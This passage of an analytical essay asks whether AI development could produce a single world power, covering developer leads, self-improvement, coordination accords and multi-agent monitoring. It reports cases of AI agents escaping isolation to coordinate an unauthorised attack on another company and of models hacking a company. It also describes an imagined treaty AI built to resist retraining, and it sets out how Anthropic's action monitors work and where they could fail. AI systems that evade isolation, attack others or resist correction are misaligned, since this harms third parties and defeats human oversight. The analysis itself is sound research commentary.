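| Condition | Cells in a body | States in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reproductive interest | Their genes have a future only through the same eggs or sperm | One state can prosper while another collapses |
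| Division of labour | Most cells do a few jobs | States specialise in some goods but keep their own courts, police and usually armies |
| Dependence | Few cells survive for long outside the body | Most states would be poorer alone, but many would survive |
| Little conflict inside | Cheats usually die with the body | States prepare for war with each other |

States come closest to meeting the condition on division of labour. For instance, Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. But trade has not made large states helpless without each other. After Western countries cut much of their trade with Russia in 2022, its economy shrank by less than 2 per cent that year and then grew again, partly because it sold more to China and India.

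Bodies also became united because those that held together well left more offspring than those that did not, a process the world as a whole cannot go through. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026) explains that after a transition, natural selection acts on the larger whole and no longer on its individual parts. Selection between rival blocs might make each bloc more united, but a single world state would have no competitors and no offspring. It could become united by design or by conquest, but cells provide no precedent for either.

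### Two readings of the record

Assadi points out that the history of life can be read as pointing towards a world government or away from one. At first, the most complex organisms were single cells. Then came simple bodies such as sponges, then bodies with specialised organs, and then animals that live in groups. Human societies have also grown, from bands to very large states. Assadi thinks it may be reasonable to extrapolate this rise in the highest level of organisation to a world government. But he observes that no organism has ever included all life, just as no state has ever ruled the whole world.

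Both observations are correct, but the first is weaker evidence for a singleton than it may seem. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they generally do. The highest level of complexity can rise even without such a tendency. Suppose 1,024 lineages start at the lowest possible level, and each has an even chance of rising one level in every period. On average, one of them will rise in each of the first ten periods.

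Simpler organisms have also survived each transition. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that a new level of organisation joins the older ones without replacing them. Bacteria still live almost everywhere, including inside the animals that evolved after them. Most human bands and chiefdoms, by contrast, lost their independence to states, so human history fits the expectation of a single winner somewhat better than the history of life does.

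The second observation is also limited, because no organism ever planned to unite all life, whereas people can set up a world authority on purpose. They have also had the means to govern worldwide for only a century or two. Assadi allows for an exception at the beginning of life, when there may have been only one organism. If so, its descendants grew different and began to compete.

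## Competition and coordination among AI developers and AI agents

People who expect a singleton today most often expect it to come from AI. In their scenario, one developer gets ahead, its systems speed up the research that produces their successors, and its rivals never catch up. Bostrom set out this argument in 2014. Several companies have since raced to build general AI systems, and their record now makes it possible to test parts of the argument.

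### How long do leads last?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

This count exaggerates how often one company overtakes another, because it includes cases where a company's new model overtakes its own earlier one. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's models led from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Epoch also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point,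 but in Epoch's later figures GPT-5.5 Pro is narrowly ahead.

The table below gives the best score from each of six developers in those figures. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so points can be roughly converted into time.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
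| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | About a week |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 to 7 months |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |

The order had changed again by September. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles a different index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second and Meta third among developers.

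The United States leads China in AI by about half a year, a wider gap than the few weeks between the two leading companies. If the American government took over the country's developers or made them work together, the lead over China would matter instead of one company's lead over another.

Models that anyone can download and run also make it harder for a leader to dominate. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of these open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent leading model that was not significantly better than the best open model. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score higher than the old leader. Epoch thinks both figures may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on tests that developers cannot see in advance.

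The outcome in the Lag-Attack-Defense model also depends on how long attack and defence take, but Epoch's figures measure only the lag. They show that no developer has so far kept a large lead for long, at least in released models.

### Why a short public lead could hide a large one

Epoch notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company used an unreleased model for four months to build the next one, the public index would not reflect the progress until the company released one of the two models. Its rivals may be holding models back too, so outsiders cannot tell whether the true gap is larger than the public one.

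A lead of a few weeks could also become decisive if AI began to improve itself much faster. The leads Epoch measured all come from years when AI contributed much less to its own improvement than it might in future.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI system, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a human supervises. AI either led or worked closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the research. It did not yet work without human involvement in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic drew these figures from internal messages and documents, so outsiders have to take them largely on trust.

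A month earlier, Anthropic had judged that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because the tasks that AI does not speed up limit the pace of the whole project. If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long, the whole job still takes 56 per cent of the time it did before, so research is only 1.8 times as fast. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people at Anthropic had become the bottleneck, because they could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

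By the same arithmetic, progress could accelerate abruptly. If AI also made the other half of the job eight times as fast, research would speed up from 1.8 times its old pace to eight times. Most of the gain would come as the last bottlenecks disappeared.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power only if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. It roughly estimates that each point has made research about 9 per cent more productive since developers introduced AI agents that write code.

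The threshold depends on whether AI tools improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that when AI algorithms become twice as efficient, the index rises by about 4.5 points, but research effort must then roughly double to keep progress at the same rate, because the easier improvements are gone. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, AI would supply almost all of the extra effort. If each point adds 9 per cent, AI would raise effort by only about half, and the developer would have to provide the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

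Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but they think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out its passing the threshold soon. The 9 per cent is a rough estimate that depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and the results of such surveys vary widely. Technical workers told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 for one of its models. AI companies also publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI researchers, which is one of the figures outsiders would need to tell whether a developer had crossed the threshold.

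### Faster progress for one developer or for all

AI could improve itself rapidly without giving anyone a permanent lead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this process rather like an epidemic, in which cases multiply if each infected person infects more than one other. In the model, improvements multiply if each one leads, through better AI researchers, to more than one further improvement of the same size. The number of further improvements depends on how much an advance helps research, how much of that help survives testing and deployment, and how much harder the next advance has become.

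Progress can pass this threshold before anybody notices, since growth just above it is very slow. The time needed to build each new system also limits how fast growth can be. If each improvement leads to 1.2 more and a development cycle takes four months, a small gain takes at least 15 months to double. With one-week cycles, it could double in about four weeks.

Developers also learn from each other by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools. Burtsev finds that this sharing can make progress self-amplifying across the whole field even if no developer could achieve that alone. The following example applies his model to two equally productive developers. The first two columns give the further improvement that each developer gets from one unit of its own progress and from one unit of its rival's. The sum of these columns shows whether the developers' common progress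 amplifies itself, and the first column minus the second shows whether the gap between the developers does.

| From its own progress | From its rival's progress | Common progress | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Multiplies (1.1) | Shrinks (0.3) |
| 1.1 | 0 | Multiplies (1.1) | Widens (1.1) |
| 1.3 | 0.1 | Multiplies (1.4) | Widens (1.2) |

In the top row, progress takes off but the trailing developer catches up, so self-improvement by itself does not produce a singleton. In the middle row, the developers share nothing and the leader pulls further ahead. The short leads of the past three years suggest that AI development has been closer to the top row. It could move toward the other rows if companies became more secretive or if their own AI researchers came to matter much more than outside ideas.

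Burtsev also expects the process to slow within any one approach to AI as the remaining improvements become harder to find. A developer that had pulled ahead might then lose its advantage unless it found a new approach or had already used its lead.

### What concentrated computing power adds

A company can copy a rival's ideas, but it still has to get its own chips. This matters more as AI does more of the research, because a company's chips limit how many AI researchers it can run.

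Older estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one extra point on Epoch's index is worth roughly as much as running the same AI researchers on 16 to 35 per cent more computing power. By this measure, a developer using open models, which were about eight points behind in early 2026, would need roughly 3 to 11 times the leader's computing power to do the same amount of research. Between OpenAI and Anthropic, which were only 0.3 points apart, a 10 per cent advantage in computing power would matter more than the difference between their models. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these estimates are out of date and combine studies of different tasks. Many mediocre researchers may also miss a discovery that a better one would make.

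Computing power also limits how many ideas a developer can test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models. A developer with many more chips could therefore keep increasing its lead even if AI never started to improve itself at an accelerating rate. This would be a slower route to dominance than the one Bostrom described and would give rivals and governments longer to react.

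A company can hide an algorithm on a laptop, but it would struggle to hide a large data centre from governments, because the centre needs land, a power supply and chips that few factories can make. The state where the data centre stands can tax, regulate or seize it. Concentrated computing power may therefore help a government to become the dominant actor more than it helps a company.

### Attempts to slow the race

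Most models that reach the top stay there only briefly, so a leading developer that stopped work for two months in mid-2026 could expect to be overtaken. Each developer may therefore want all of them to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone, which is a collective action problem. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, with a way to verify that everyone complied.

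On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, calling in an essay for government regulation and a broader slowdown. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia replied that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

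Two agreements followed within three weeks. On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Four days later, Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal safety controls.

| Measure | What the parties undertook | Level of coordination |
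|---|---|---|
| Amodei's call | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same | The start of a shared convention (2) |
| US–China dialogue | To talk, and to use a channel for reporting incidents | Contact (1) |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise | A shared convention (2) |
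| A verified global pause, which nobody has yet agreed to | To slow or stop, with inspection | An enforced agreement (3), if the parties punished violations |

Unlike a driver who ignores the rule of the road, a company that quietly did less safety work than it had promised might gain time on its rivals. The auditor could make this harder to hide, but the accord gives nobody the power to impose a penalty. It also lets the companies set their own pace of development.

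Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering that its models had hacked another company. Self-interest can thus lead a company to stop when its own systems become hard to control, but it gives the company much less reason to stop when only a rival's systems are dangerous.

Unlike independent powers, the six companies are already subject to a government that could turn the accord into law, though the American government has chosen not to. If it changed its mind, coordination among American developers could go straight from relying on convention to being enforced by a final authority, without any change in how the world is governed. China and the United States have no common authority above them. In September they even used different names for their talks, which the Americans called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S.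 AI Dialogue".

Developers can also coordinate more modestly by publishing comparable information. Anthropic has urged other developers to release figures like its own on AI-led research, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that OpenAI will regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI. Such reports could reduce the private information that makes bargains fail, especially if outsiders checked them. But the developers decide what to measure, and a developer that had made a decisive breakthrough would have good reason to stop publishing.

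### Do copies of one model act as one?

A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. If the copies all pursued the same ends, they would be more united than any army. Whoever controlled them, or the copies themselves, could then act on a very large scale without persuading anyone else to help.

In August 2026 METR reported that, during a test the previous month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on another company's systems. Agents can therefore organise a large joint action without human direction. But around 500 agents did not take part, and we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether they refused, never saw the messages or were busy with something else.

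METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. So their common aim seems to have come from their shared task, and may not have lasted beyond the test. To form a world optimiser (level 5), agents would have to keep the same goals across different tasks, owners and instructions.

Copies of an AI model have the same training, but they quickly come to differ in what they know and what someone has asked them to do. If a buyer and a seller each hire a copy of the same model to negotiate, the copies may reason alike and still work for opposite sides. Similar reasoning can be dangerous even if the copies have no common plan or organisation, because they may all make the same mistake at the same moment.

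Agents inside one company are already under a common authority. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checked each action before the agent could take it. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. A second system looked for problems that develop gradually or across several agents. It flagged about 100,000 records a week, about 50 of which reached a human.

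People therefore see only a tiny fraction of what the agents do, and the company's control depends on automatic monitors, which are useful only if they do not share the agents' blind spots. The arrangement resembles a well-policed state more than a single mind, since the agents can have different goals as long as the monitors can stop them. This works on computers that Anthropic runs, but no such monitor covers agents that belong to different companies and countries.

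### An AI that enforces a treaty

Superintelligent AI might unite the world by agreement. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between the United States and China in which each acquires an AI far more capable than people. Neither government can check what the other's AI is doing, so the two AIs design a new one, called Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce a treaty between them. It must put that duty above any later order and resist attempts to retrain it.

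Such an AI would remove the commitment problem that has made most proposals for controlling powerful weapons fail. It would also bind the two countries more tightly than an ordinary treaty, because independent states can withdraw from an enforced agreement, as several have done recently. If neither government could defeat the AI or order it to stop, it would be a final authority (level 4) on everything the treaty covered, though the countries might still disagree about everything else.

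The main difficulty in building such an AI is that each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design. Verification technologies could help, but people would have to rely on AI systems to check an AI they did not fully understand. The governments also have to act before one of them gets so far ahead that it no longer needs an agreement.

*AI 2027* does not treat the joint AI as a guarantee of safety. In one of its two endings, the AIs that design the treaty do not share human goals, and they use it to divide the world's resources between themselves. In the other, countries eventually join a federal world government that the United States clearly dominates. The scenario illustrates how a treaty might turn into a singleton, but it is a story about one possible course of events and provides no evidence about how often treaties would do so.

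### Proposals for many AIs

Other writers want to prevent any single AI or organisation from gaining final authority. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post on ideas the Foresight Institute would like to fund, collects several such proposals. "Comprehensive AI Services" would combine many specialised systems, each performing a limited task, to do what a general superintelligence could do. "Gaming the Future" would extend the institutions that help people cooperate voluntarily, such as rights, contracts and checks and balances, so that they also cover AI systems.

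One practical idea is to give everyone a personal AI that looks for mutually beneficial deals, negotiates them and helps enforce them. Many useful agreements never happen because the parties do not find each other, negotiating costs too much or they do not trust each other to deliver. Easier bargaining could solve some collective action problems without a central authority. But a developer that could take what it wanted would have no reason to bargain.

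Strong computer security has to deal with that case, and the post offers the secure software seL4 as a model. It divides a computer system into separate parts and gives each one access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part cannot reach the rest. The comparison also supports a limited central authority, since a small core program keeps the parts separate by controlling what each can access. A world of many AIs might need something similar to keep them from attacking each other, unless defence became so strong that each could protect itself.

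The post argues against a single centre partly on the grounds that trying to create one would be dangerous. Other powers might attack a project if they believed it was about to take over the world. A single organisation could also lock in the wrong values, attract people who want power for its own sake and miss deception that a larger number of independent testers would notice. But the post acknowledges that many powerful AIs could spread dangerous weapons, leave the world permanently exposed to attempted takeovers and trap everyone in harmful competition.

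Both sets of dangers could be real, but they are mostly reasons to prefer one outcome or the other. They affect the likelihood of a singleton only if people act on them. Fear of a takeover could lead states to restrain the leading developer or to race harder themselves.

### What specialists expect

Surveys of specialists have touched on the likelihood of a singleton but have not asked about it directly. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Seventy-five replied. In one scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of "complete world domination", as in Bostrom's book. The respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own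 answers. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, it excluded good singletons and could not show how likely the respondents thought a singleton was overall.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some of these researchers about the argument that, once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. The question did not cover who would control the technology, and many developers could stay close together during a tenfold acceleration if they kept learning from each other. Both surveys also predate the AI agents that now do a large part of their developers' research, so the same people might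 answer differently today.
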